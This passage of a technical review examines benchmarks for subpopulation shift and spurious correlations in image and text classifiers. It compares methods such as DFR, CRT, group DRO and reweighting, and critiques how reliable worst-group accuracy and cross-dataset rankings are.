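$$\frac{\log 5.7}{\log 48} \approx 0.45.$$

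For waterbirds on land, the same calculation gives $\log 3.3 / \log 62$, or 29%. Balancing the classes should therefore achieve more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, and it did. Reweighting by class raised worst-group accuracy by 12.0 points on CelebA, which is 37% of the 32.1 points that reweighting by group gained. On Waterbirds it raised it by 2.8 points, or 16% of 17.8. (The scores for group reweighting come from models chosen on the test set, so these percentages are probably somewhat too low.)

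*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why its method also did well under subpopulation shift and shifts over time, even though the method uses only class labels. The paper suggests this may be because such shifts change the error rates of whole classes, so a model that is less sensitive to those changes is partly protected.

On MultiNLI, no method beat ERM by more than 0.4 points without attribute annotations. When Yang and colleagues supplied them, the leads over ERM were 9.2 points for group DRO, 6.5 for LISA and 5.5 for resampling. The lack of attribute information therefore largely explains the failure on this dataset. It is less clear how much the gains have to do with attribute imbalance, because MultiNLI also contains a correlation between negation words and the contradiction label.

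### Balancing the features and the classifier separately

Yang and colleagues also tested which part of a network benefits from balanced data. They split each network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier, the last layer, which turns those numbers into a prediction. They trained each part normally, on balanced samples, or with a reweighted loss. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, averaged over the datasets they assigned to each type of shift.

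| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

They concluded that the features from ordinary training are good enough for spurious correlation and class imbalance, but that attribute imbalance needs better features. The first half is well supported, since balancing the classifier produced large gains for both types and balancing the features produced none. It also agrees with the earlier experiment on grey backgrounds, where networks trained on highly correlated data had still learned what the birds look like.

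The evidence on attribute imbalance is weaker. The gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the variation between runs, since ERM's score on MultiNLI alone has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The experiment also balanced classes that were already nearly even in the two datasets marked only for attribute imbalance. The classes in ImageNetBG and Living17 are exactly even, so the values of −0.4 for attribute generalization also don't show whether better features or a different kind of classifier would help.

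### Where DFR's gain on Waterbirds comes from

DFR gained 19.9 points on Waterbirds and CRT gained only 7.2, probably because DFR retrains the last layer on the validation set, where the backgrounds are evenly split within each class. If so, DFR's lead should shrink or disappear on datasets whose validation set has the same mix as the training set.

The scores fit this prediction fairly well. DFR's two largest leads over CRT are on the two datasets with deliberately even validation sets, Waterbirds (12.7 points) and NICO++ (4.7 points). On the other ten datasets, CRT is ahead by 1.5 points on average. CelebA is a partial exception, since DFR leads there by 4.1 points.

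Another possible explanation is that DFR's retraining images are new to the network, which has already fitted the training images almost perfectly. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that class-balanced retraining needs held-out data to reach its best worst-group accuracy. But if new images were enough, DFR should beat CRT on most datasets, and it does so on only four of 12.

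More direct evidence comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which controlled the group balance of both the training and the held-out data. Retraining tended to improve on ERM if and only if the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data. Most of DFR's advantage on Waterbirds thus seems to come from a validation set without the correlation. If DFR had only matched CRT's score on Waterbirds, its average over the 12 datasets would have been about 65.1% instead of 66.2%, below CRT's 66.1%.

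The even validation set also makes DFR's small gain on NICO++ harder to interpret. The validation images include combinations of class and context that are missing from the training set, so DFR's last layer has been trained on examples of groups that are meant to be unseen.

### No single best method in the 2021 study

The study by Wiles and colleagues partly supports each side. They trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. Four of the datasets show computer-generated or photographed objects under controlled conditions. The other two are Camelyon17 (tissue slides) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs). They imposed three shifts on each dataset: spurious correlation, low-data drift (rare attribute values) and unseen data shift (missing attribute values).

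The best method depended on the type of shift. Under spurious correlation, it was CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an image while preserving the rest. For example, it can turn a blue square red to create a combination that is rare in the training data. Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet did best. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and standard image augmentation (random crops and similar changes) did best overall.

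The ranking of methods changed from shift to shift, but a method that led under one shift usually still helped under the others. CycleGAN gave smaller gains under low-data drift and unseen data shift, and pretraining often gave a strong boost under all three shifts.

The dataset mattered as much as the type of shift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining was best on the controlled datasets but not on the two natural ones. The best methods on Camelyon17 were augmentation and DANN, which learns features that a second network cannot use to identify the domain. The best on iWildCam were a vision transformer and a simple network without convolutions. Random colour changes harmed performance on Camelyon17's tissue slides but were essential on two of the controlled datasets, where colour was irrelevant to the label.

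Swapping the label and the attribute changed the result, even though the kind of shift stayed the same. On dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, every method classified colours perfectly when some shapes were missing from training, but not all methods succeeded at classifying shapes when some colours were missing. A likely reason is that colour is easy to read from an image whatever the shape.

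Wiles and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can choose the best method from the dataset alone. The amount of data also matters. When they shrank the training set, general image augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still performed well.

### Consistent gains in the 2025 study

Jeon and colleagues adopted the same three shifts and combined them. They tested 26 algorithms on 168 source-target pairs, each with a training set that has some shift and a test set, and trained over 100,000 models. Of these pairs, 165 come from five controlled datasets with one label and three attributes each. The three attributes allow nine settings with a single shift and 24 with combinations per dataset. The other three pairs are natural datasets from WILDS.

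The claim of consistency is based on changes in accuracy relative to a ResNet-18, averaged over the controlled datasets. Methods that raised accuracy under one shift tended to raise it under the others, even when they were designed for only one. General image augmentation was the clearest example, while most specialized algorithms brought limited gains.

The next table shows how much these gains depend on the data. It gives average accuracy for the ResNet-18 and the change in points for several groups of methods, averaged over all shifts. "Scratch" means training from random weights.

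| | Controlled, scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Natural, scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Image augmentation, 4 methods | +7.4 | +2.2 | −2.7 | +6.7 |
| De-biasing, 3 methods | +2.3 | −3.7 | −6.0 | −0.1 |
| Group DRO | +0.8 | −0.3 | −5.7 | +2.8 |
| Single-domain generalization, 4 methods | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +6.1 |
| IRM and 2 related methods | −1.9 | −0.5 | −6.3 | +2.3 |

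De-biasing methods try to remove spurious correlations without attribute annotations, and single-domain generalization methods prepare a model for new domains using data from only one. None of the five groups of methods improved on the ResNet-18 in all four columns. Augmentation came closest, but it lowered accuracy on the natural datasets when training started from random weights. Most of that loss came from Camelyon17, where accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.2%. Pretraining was more reliable and improved nearly every model on both kinds of data.

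### Better learning or robustness to a shift?

Augmentation also raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on training data with no shift. This complicates the finding because the training sets in the controlled experiments had only 49 to 1,600 images. A method that helps a network learn from few images will raise accuracy under every shift, even if it does nothing about the shift itself.

One can separate the two effects by subtracting the gain without a shift. Let $A_s(m)$ be the accuracy of method $m$ after training under shift $s$, let $m_0$ be the baseline, and let $s = 0$ stand for evenly mixed training data. The gain specific to the shift is

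$$\big[A_s(m) - A_s(m_0)\big] - \big[A_0(m) - A_0(m_0)\big].$$

Suppose augmentation adds seven points of accuracy under each of three shifts and seven points without any shift. Its gain is consistent across the shifts, but the gain specific to each shift is zero. Someone who only wants the most accurate model can ignore this distinction, but it matters for the claim that robustness to one shift carries over to another.

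The definitions of the shifts may also make the results look more consistent. In the low-data drift of Jeon and colleagues, one colour is rare, and shapes are unevenly distributed among the images of that colour. This associates shape (the label) with colour (the attribute), so the setting contains some spurious correlation as well as attribute imbalance.

### Differences in scores, methods and data

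The choice of score can hide or magnify a gain. The test sets of Jeon and colleagues contain equal numbers of each combination of label and attributes, so average accuracy on them weights every group equally. SubpopBench includes a comparable score, accuracy averaged equally over the groups. The table compares gains over ERM on these two scores when the attributes are known.

| Dataset and method | Gain on the worst group | Gain averaged over groups |
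|---|---|---|
| CelebA, reweighting | +27.1 | +5.7 |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | +17.8 | +7.6 |
| CivilComments, resampling | +9.6 | +1.5 |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | +9.2 | +1.1 |

Rebalancing mainly raises accuracy on the worst group, sometimes at the expense of other groups. An average over groups therefore shows only a fraction of that gain, whereas it shows the full gain from a method that improves all groups equally. On that average, a nine-point gain on the worst group of MultiNLI looks negligible. Reporting worst-group accuracy as well would not have been practical for every controlled dataset. The DeepFashion test set, for example, has 80 images for 16 combinations, or five per combination.

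The studies also tested different remedies. Augmentation and pretraining change which features a network learns, and good features can help under many shifts. Reweighting and resampling change how much each group counts, which helps only if the original proportions were the problem and the method knows the relevant groups. Mixup is the only general augmentation method in SubpopBench, and its average without attributes is 60.0%, almost the same as ERM's. That isn't strong evidence against augmentation, since Mixup blends whole examples rather than cropping, rotating or recolouring them. The two studies agree on pretraining. Yang and colleagues found that larger pretraining datasets usually raised worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and NICO++, which contain different types of shift.

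Class imbalance explains another part of the disagreement. Neither Wiles and colleagues nor Jeon and colleagues treat it as a separate shift among their three, but all the SubpopBench datasets with large gains have it. A comparison without class imbalance leaves out the setting where simple rebalancing does best.

Controlled datasets let researchers vary one shift at a time, but they may favour methods that happen to suit their attributes. For example, random colour changes are an obvious remedy when a researcher has introduced a correlation with colour, but are less obviously suitable for hospital slides, where colour may carry information about the tissue.

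### When several shifts occur together

Jeon and colleagues found that combined shifts were harder than single ones on average, and that accuracy tended to fall as the number of shifts grew. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by unseen data shift and low-data drift. It was even harder than the other two combined, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference. To compare the shifts fairly, they used training sets of equal size, which limited this analysis mainly to dSprites and CelebA.

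The second shift may have lowered accuracy so little because a spurious correlation had already brought it close to chance, leaving little room for a further drop. dSprites has three shapes and three colours, and under spurious correlation, colour matches shape in 99% of the training images. A model that relied entirely on colour would be right on one third of an evenly mixed test set, which is no better than guessing.

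The ranking also depends on how strong each shift is. In the same dataset, a missing colour affects one third of the test images, while a colour-shape correlation is misleading for two thirds. Suppose a model is right on 90% of images with familiar colours and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 90\% + \frac{1}{3} \times 33\% \approx 71\%,$$

compared with 33% for the model that follows colour under the correlation. A weaker correlation could easily be less harmful than a missing value. For CelebA, the unseen data shift is also more extreme than the definition of Wiles and colleagues allows. Its attributes have only two values each, so removing one leaves a single value in training instead of the required two.

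The strength of a shift can change how methods rank, as well as how difficult the shift is on average. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on style changes that increase in small steps. For a cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength, but for a painting style, a vision transformer led at low strength and fell behind at high strength. This is only indirect evidence about subpopulation shift, because the tests compare network architectures and the shifts change the contents of groups instead of their shares. Still, it suggests that comparing methods at one strength may not show which is better for a given type of shift.

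### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

A method from 2025 appears to break the pattern in SubpopBench, because it also improves on ERM where the classes are even. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* keeps the features of an ERM network fixed and replaces its last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each one has a prototype for every class, which is a learned point in the space of features, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest to the input. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $p_j^{(y)}$ the prototype of class $y$ in classifier $j$, and $D$ a scaled distance, the ensemble averages the probabilities

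$$P_j(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(y)})}}{\sum_k e^{-D(f(x),\,p_j^{(k)})}}.$$

To keep the classifiers from becoming near copies, each trains on a different class-balanced sample of the validation set. A penalty also discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions. Both steps are meant to make different prototypes represent different subgroups of a class, such as gulls standing on land and diving birds on water, without subgroup annotations.

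The table shows worst-group accuracy without attributes. The columns for stronger ERM start from a network with longer training and, for images, more augmentation.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with ensemble | Stronger ERM | Stronger ERM with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 91.0% | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
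| CheXpert | 41.7% | – | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| NICO++ | 35.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| Living17 | 48.0% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% |

Stronger ordinary training (the third column of scores) raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points on Waterbirds, 8.9 on CelebA and 9.6 on ImageNetBG, where no method in the original benchmark had gained more than 1.4 points. These results are consistent with Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that general improvements in training can help with several types of shift. However, worst-group accuracy fell by about two points on both MetaShift and NICO++.

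The CheXpert result needs more caution. The stronger ERM's score of 75.6% almost equals DFR's 75.8%, which would eliminate the largest gain in SubpopBench. But its average accuracy also fell from 88.6% to 79.4%, close to CRT's 79.1%. Its trade-off was therefore much the same as a class-balanced model's, and longer training with augmentation doesn't obviously explain why.

The ensemble's gains for attribute imbalance were modest. It added 2.9 to 4.4 points on MultiNLI, but only 1.2 points to the stronger network on CheXpert, and it lowered that network's score on CivilComments by half a point.

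The results on attribute generalization look better but have complications on all three datasets. On NICO++, the ensemble trains on validation images that include the combinations missing from the training set. On Living17, the baseline of 48.0% is far above the 27.7% that Yang and colleagues reported for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet probably explains the difference, and if so, the network had already seen the subclasses that were meant to be new. The ensemble's score on Living17 also ranged from 55.3% to 63.0%, depending on the setting that controls how sharply probabilities change with distance. The comparison is cleanest on ImageNetBG, where the ensemble added 11.1 points to the ordinary network but only 1.7 to the stronger one. Better training and a better classifier therefore seem to achieve much of the same improvement.

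Attribute annotations still made a large difference on datasets with balanced classes. When the ensemble used them to balance its validation samples by group, its score with the stronger network rose from 83.6% to 91.7% on MetaShift and from 70.9% to 75.3% on MultiNLI. The small gains on MetaShift in the 2023 benchmark were therefore not due to a limit on the score possible with its images.

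## Whether datasets agree on which method is best

Datasets do not always agree on which method is best. In 2024, Bell and colleagues took the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for SubpopBench and computed the Pearson correlation between the methods' scores on each pair of datasets. This correlation is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. It was mild for Waterbirds and CelebA and negative for Waterbirds and NICO++. DFR had the best score on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

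### How much depends on one method

The published tables cover 19 methods when attributes are known and 17 when they are not. One outlying method can change the correlations a great deal, as recalculating them from the published scores shows:

| Datasets | Attributes | All methods | Without one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Known | 0.38 | 0.70 without MMD |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | Known | −0.15 | 0.18 without DFR |
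| Waterbirds and CelebA | Unknown | 0.30 | 0.02 without DFR |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | Unknown | 0.39 | −0.12 without DFR |

When attributes are known, Waterbirds and CelebA agree fairly well on how methods compare once MMD is excluded. MMD scored 24.4% on the worst group of CelebA, almost 29 points below the next-lowest method.

Leaving out DFR reverses the sign of the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++, both when attributes are known and when they are unknown. With known attributes, DFR scored 91.0% on Waterbirds but only 23.7% on NICO++. With unknown attributes, it was the best method on both, at 89.0% and 38.0%. The best-known example of disagreement between datasets therefore holds in only one of the two settings. The correlation in that setting is −0.15 over 19 methods, with a rough 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.33. This shows no clear agreement between the datasets, but it doesn't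 show that methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that some datasets disagree with the others because they are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. Their argument starts from the purpose of such a test, which is to show how well a method prevents the failures that these correlations cause in ordinary training. They derive three requirements from it:

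- **ERM Failure:** ERM must do worse on some groups than on others, or there is nothing to fix. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative Power:** different methods must get different scores, or the dataset cannot rank them. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent Validity:** datasets that measure the same thing should rank methods similarly. Bell and colleagues take that thing to be difficulty due to spurious correlation, as measured by $K$. The correlation between two datasets should then fall as the difference in $K$ grows, and the measure is the rate at which it falls.

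A convergent validity of 0.41, for example, means that the correlation with other datasets drops by 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in $K$. For these tests, Bell and colleagues trained the models themselves, with attributes known, and selected them on validation data. The table shows their results for ten datasets. CMNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label.

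| Dataset | ERM's spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA, 86.98% |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | Reweighting, 90.50% |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR, 87.78% |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | CBLoss, 75.08% |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | Group DRO, 72.53% |
| CMNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA, 71.09% |
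| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | Resampling, 80.00% |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT, 78.22% |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Group DRO, 91.75% |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Group DRO, 75.58% |

(CBLoss is a form of class or group reweighting that gives less extra weight to very small groups than plain reweighting does.)

Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants are checks on the criteria. Citybirds differs from Waterbirds only in its backgrounds, so the two should be equally valid, and they do have the same convergent validity. The best method still differs between them, but the gaps are small. LISA is best on Waterbirds, 0.3 points above reweighting, and reweighting is best on Citybirds, 2.0 points above LISA.

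Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes but no correlation that a network can readily use, so it should fail all three tests. It fails only convergent validity. A gap between groups and a spread between methods are therefore not enough to show that a spurious correlation is responsible. Class imbalance may explain both here, since 77% of the training images have the same label.

### Why ImageNetBG and MultiNLI fail

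ImageNetBG fails all three tests. Its only groups are nine equally large classes, so rebalancing changes nothing and most methods score about the same. This result applies to this version of the dataset, which lacks background annotations, not to the original idea of testing reliance on backgrounds.

However, the reported spread of 0.65 points across groups is hard to reconcile with other results. Yang and colleagues report that ERM averages 88.4% on ImageNetBG and 81.0% on its worst class. If one of nine equal classes is 7.4 points below the average, the standard deviation must be at least 2.6 points. A spread of 2.6 would still be the smallest in the table, but it is four times the reported value.

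MultiNLI passes the first two tests, with a clear gap between groups and a large spread between methods, but it fails because its correlation with other datasets does not decrease as the difference in $K$ grows. Bell and colleagues criticize the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its creators did not intend, not the dataset itself.

The evidence for this verdict is weak by the paper's own standard. The paper leaves CivilComments out of a later experiment because $K$ is not comparable between BERT and ResNet-50. MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text datasets in the table, so MultiNLI's $K$ can be compared only with CivilComments's, and a slope cannot be estimated from one point. The same objection applies to CivilComments's passing score.

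### Testing the premises

Disagreement between datasets is a problem only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. NICO++ has almost no correlation between label and attribute, and some of its test groups are missing from the training set. A method that does well on Waterbirds and badly on NICO++ may suit one type of shift but not the other. This is consistent with convergent validity in principle, since dissimilar datasets should disagree. But convergent validity describes similarity by a single number, $K$, and CheXpert has almost the same $K$ as Waterbirds, probably because CheXpert's classes are uneven.

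A similar $K$ does not guarantee that two datasets rank methods similarly. In the published scores without attributes, the correlation between Waterbirds and CheXpert is only 0.13. The correlation between CelebA and CheXpert is 0.80, even though CelebA's $K$ is more than one unit higher. CelebA and CheXpert both have very uneven classes, and without attributes the methods can balance only classes. These scores do not refute the original analysis, which used known attributes.

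Discriminative Power depends on the methods as well as the dataset. If all methods are equally weak, their scores will be close together even on a good test. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this but do not expect it to matter in practice, because ERM is one of the methods and ERM Failure shows that there is room to improve on it. However, every method could still fail as badly as ERM. MultiNLI without attributes comes close to this case, since methods clearly beat ERM there only when they know the groups. Discriminative Power also has no fixed threshold. ImageNetBG fails with a spread of 2.16 points, while MetaShift passes with 2.95.

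Bell and colleagues point out that a large spread can also come from a few outliers. They cite the standard deviation of the published scores on NICO++ with known attributes, 5.8 points, as evidence that the dataset still separates methods. The standard deviation falls to 3.1 points when DFR and a reweighted version of CRT are excluded.

Bell and colleagues estimate each slope for Convergent Validity from at most ten other datasets and give no confidence intervals. They also report that datasets in WILDS disagree, but the table they base this on has only four methods. Correlations over so few methods can be very imprecise. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) computes correlations between worst-group accuracy and another score over three to five methods, and six of its eight confidence intervals run from almost −1 to almost +1.

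### Noise in the NICO++ scores

A ranking is valid only if repeating the comparison on the same dataset gives roughly the same order. Seven datasets appear in both the experiments of Bell and colleagues and the published tables for known attributes, but the same method wins in both only on CelebA and MultiNLI. Model selection may explain part of the difference, since the published models were the best on test data. Still, focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model finds difficult, came first on NICO++ in one set of experiments, while 14 of the 19 methods beat it in the other.

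Worst-group scores on NICO++ are especially noisy because some come from pairs of class and context with fewer than 50 test images. Yang and colleagues' test set would have 18,000 images if each of the 360 pairs had 50. It has 17,483, so at least 11 pairs have fewer than 50, and some may have none.

Each score is an average over three training runs. Simple fractions reproduce many of these averages and the margins printed beside them. The next table shows examples from the setting without attributes.

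| Method | Published score | Three runs that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 25.0 ± 0.0 | 25%, 25%, 25% |
| JTT, resampling, focal loss | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 25%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| CRT | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| ERM | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 25%, 40%, 40% |
| Balanced softmax | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 40% |

(The paper calls the margins standard deviations, but they fit these runs only as standard errors, which are smaller by a factor of √3. Balanced softmax is a loss that corrects for class sizes.)

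A score of 25% requires a group whose size is a multiple of four, 33.3% a multiple of three, and 40% a multiple of five. No group of 50 or fewer images can produce all three, so these worst-group scores must come from at least two small groups. CRT's accuracy is uncertain despite its margin of zero. All three runs used the same few test images, so their agreement doesn't show how the model would do on other images from that group.

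The scores from Bell and colleagues fit the same pattern. Group DRO has 33.33%, resampling 35.56% and focal loss 37.78%, which is what three runs would average if zero, one and two of them, respectively, scored 40% and the rest 33.3%. So the winner on NICO++ may have depended on whether one or two runs got an extra image right.

Without attributes, DFR's first place on NICO++ is not reliable either, because DFR leads ERM by 3.0 points and their scores have standard errors of 3.8 and 4.1. Across the 17 methods, the average squared standard error is 7.8 and the variance between scores is 9.4, so variation between runs could account for about 83% of that variance. If only the other 17% is real, even a dataset with the same true ranking and no noise would have an expected correlation of about $\sqrt{0.17} \approx 0.41$ with NICO++. The observed correlation with Waterbirds is 0.39. *BenchBrowser*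 (2026), which compares rankings of language models, takes into account that small test sets lower the highest agreement one can expect.

With known attributes, DFR's low worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is not just chance in one group, because its average accuracy is also low, at 75.6% compared with 84.5% for ERM. One possible reason is that DFR retrains the last layer on validation images that include some very small groups, which are hard to balance without discarding most of the data or repeating a few images many times. Chance in one group may explain more of the result for reweighted CRT, which has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the 19 methods, 23.3%. Ordinary CRT has the highest, 43.3%, but the two methods' average accuracies are nearly equal, at 85.0% for reweighted CRT and 85.2% for ordinary CRT.

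### The sampling error of a minimum

The lowest score among many groups tends to be too low even when each group's score is right on average. Let $A_g$ be the true accuracy on group $g$ and $\hat{A}_g$ the accuracy measured on a random sample of test images. In every sample, the lowest measured score is at most the measured score of the truly worst group. Averaging over samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat{A}_g\big] \le \min_g \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_g\big] = \min_g A_g.$$

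To see how large the gap can be, suppose a model is right on exactly 84% of images in every group, about ERM's average on NICO++. No group is then any harder than the rest. If groups are sampled independently, the chance that the lowest score exceeds $t$ is the product of the chances that each group's score does, which gives these expected values:

| Groups | Test images in each | Expected lowest score |
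|---|---|---|
| 4 | 642 | 82.5% |
| 360 | 50 | 67.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 56.5% |

With four groups of 642 examples each, the size of the two smaller groups in the Waterbirds test set, the score is off by only 1.5 points. With 360 groups of 50, it is about 17 points too low, and with just ten groups of five, the error is even larger.

Comparing methods on the same images removes part of this error, but not the chance variation in which group comes out worst. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this effect for language model prompts. They compared 33 prompts with a starting prompt on MultiNLI, using ten genres of text as the groups. When they divided the same test examples into ten random groups, keeping the model's answers unchanged, the number of statistically significant gains fell from 17 to zero. On all three of their datasets, picking the best of many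 prompts raised the worst-group score by chance about three times as much as it raised the score for the whole test set. Their groups were equal in size, so a few tiny groups cannot be the cause.

Small groups also inflate the measure of ERM Failure, because random errors increase the spread between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) corrects for this by subtracting the average squared standard error of the group scores from their variance. For ERM on NICO++, Bell and colleagues report a standard deviation of 11.14 points across groups. With 50 images per group, the correction lowers it to about 10, so most of the spread reflects real differences in difficulty, but the test set is too small to identify the worst group reliably.

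Averaging accuracy over several weak groups gives a less noisy score than using only the worst group. Marchenko and Somov use the mean over the worst quarter of groups, and found that results based on averages replicated more often than results based on the minimum. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) propose tuning on the accuracy of the $M$ worst groups instead of the single worst. They built 12 image datasets, each combining 20 subjects with 20 visual styles, for 400 groups per dataset. Increasing the diversity of groups changed the ranking of methods, and when there were many groups, tuning on the $M$ worst led to better final worst-group accuracy.

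### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs with 42 kinds of object, where the groups are regions of the world.

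The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the suggestion with that of two simpler strategies. Group DRO has the highest average over all benchmarks, and resampling has the highest average over the valid ones.

| New dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% (CBLoss, from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% (reweighting, from Citybirds) |
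| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
| CMNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% (LISA, from Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% (LISA, from CMNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% (resampling, from MetaShift) |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% (reweighting, from Citybirds) |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% (focal loss, from NICO++) |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

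Choosing a method by the closest benchmark gives the best result on four of the eight datasets and ties for best on NICO++. It beats the better of the two simpler strategies by 0.19 points on CelebA, 0.10 on CMNIST, 0.44 on Dollar Street and more than one point on Waterbirds. But it is 7.7 points worse than resampling on MetaShift, so always using resampling would have been slightly better on average. That comparison may favour resampling, because its average over the valid benchmarks seems to include the dataset being tested.

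The closest benchmark is sometimes not very close, and sometimes another is almost as close. CelebA's nearest neighbour differs from it by 1.04 in $K$. MetaShift is 0.62 from CMNIST and 0.65 from NICO++, so a small error in $K$ would have changed the chosen method from LISA to focal loss. CheXpert is equally close to Citybirds and Waterbirds at the published precision, and the choice of method depends on which of the two is used.

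Dollar Street is the fairest test because it played no part in developing the approach, but the evidence from it is weak. The three strategies differ by at most 0.6 points there, and the recommendation to use focal loss comes from NICO++, where one or two runs may have decided which method won. Dollar Street also has a low $K$, which Bell and colleagues take as a sign that spurious correlations are not its main difficulty.

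When attributes are known, the choice among the better methods often matters little. On the seven benchmarks in the table, resampling averages 1.3 points below the best method, the closest-benchmark choice 2.0 points and group DRO 2.3 points. Bell and colleagues also found that CRT, reweighting, resampling and group DRO typically scored high and varied little across datasets. Someone with group annotations could start with these four and compare them on validation data. Calculating $K$ would still require those annotations and two trained models.

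### Rankings in later studies

Several later studies also found that rankings change between datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) compared methods for reducing unfairness on a large collection of tabular datasets and found that none was consistently best. It also trained models to predict each method's success from properties of the dataset. One property mattered for all methods: how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. This supports the idea behind $K$ that it matters how easily an attribute can be read. But the importance of the other properties varied widely between methods, so no single number is likely to identify the best method.

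*UNMASK* (2026) reports opposite rankings of three methods on two text tasks. On CivilComments, DFR with BERT reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 67.1% for SCER and 66.0% for PoE, which trains the main model alongside one that captures the bias. The order was reversed on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but the two rankings use different scores. For the sentence task, *UNMASK* relies mainly on ordinary accuracy and a separate test set of misleading examples, because the usual negation groups overlap with the features its methods are meant to remove.

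*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) found much more agreement. On Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits, MetaShift, CivilComments and a table of incomes, DFR always ranked first, followed by group DRO, JTT and ERM. The published SubpopBench scores with known attributes partly support this. The four methods rank in the same order on Waterbirds and CelebA, and on MetaShift and CivilComments only DFR and group DRO swap places, by one point or less. The order does not hold on MultiNLI and NICO++. Much of the disagreement between datasets therefore involves either methods with similar scores or the two datasets that differ most from Waterbirds. The paper's results call for some caution because it states that all methods use ResNet-50, an image network, although one of its datasets is text and another is a table.

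The same paper predicts results on one dataset from another with a similar amount of bias, much like choosing by the closest $K$. It predicted a difference in accuracy of 2.8 points between Waterbirds and coloured digits, and the observed difference was 2.3. For CelebA and the income data, it predicted 4.1 points and the observed difference was 3.7. It counts a prediction as correct if it is within three points, which is lenient for differences of this size.

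Details of training can change a ranking as much as the dataset does. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* compared discarding, repeating and weighting examples to balance the data for ERM and DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA. The choice greatly affected worst-group accuracy for both methods but hardly changed average accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that RR-ClArC, which penalizes a network for relying on an unwanted feature, beat group DRO and DFR when optimally tuned. But its best settings did not carry over from one dataset to another, while group DRO, which has fewer settings, gave more consistent results.

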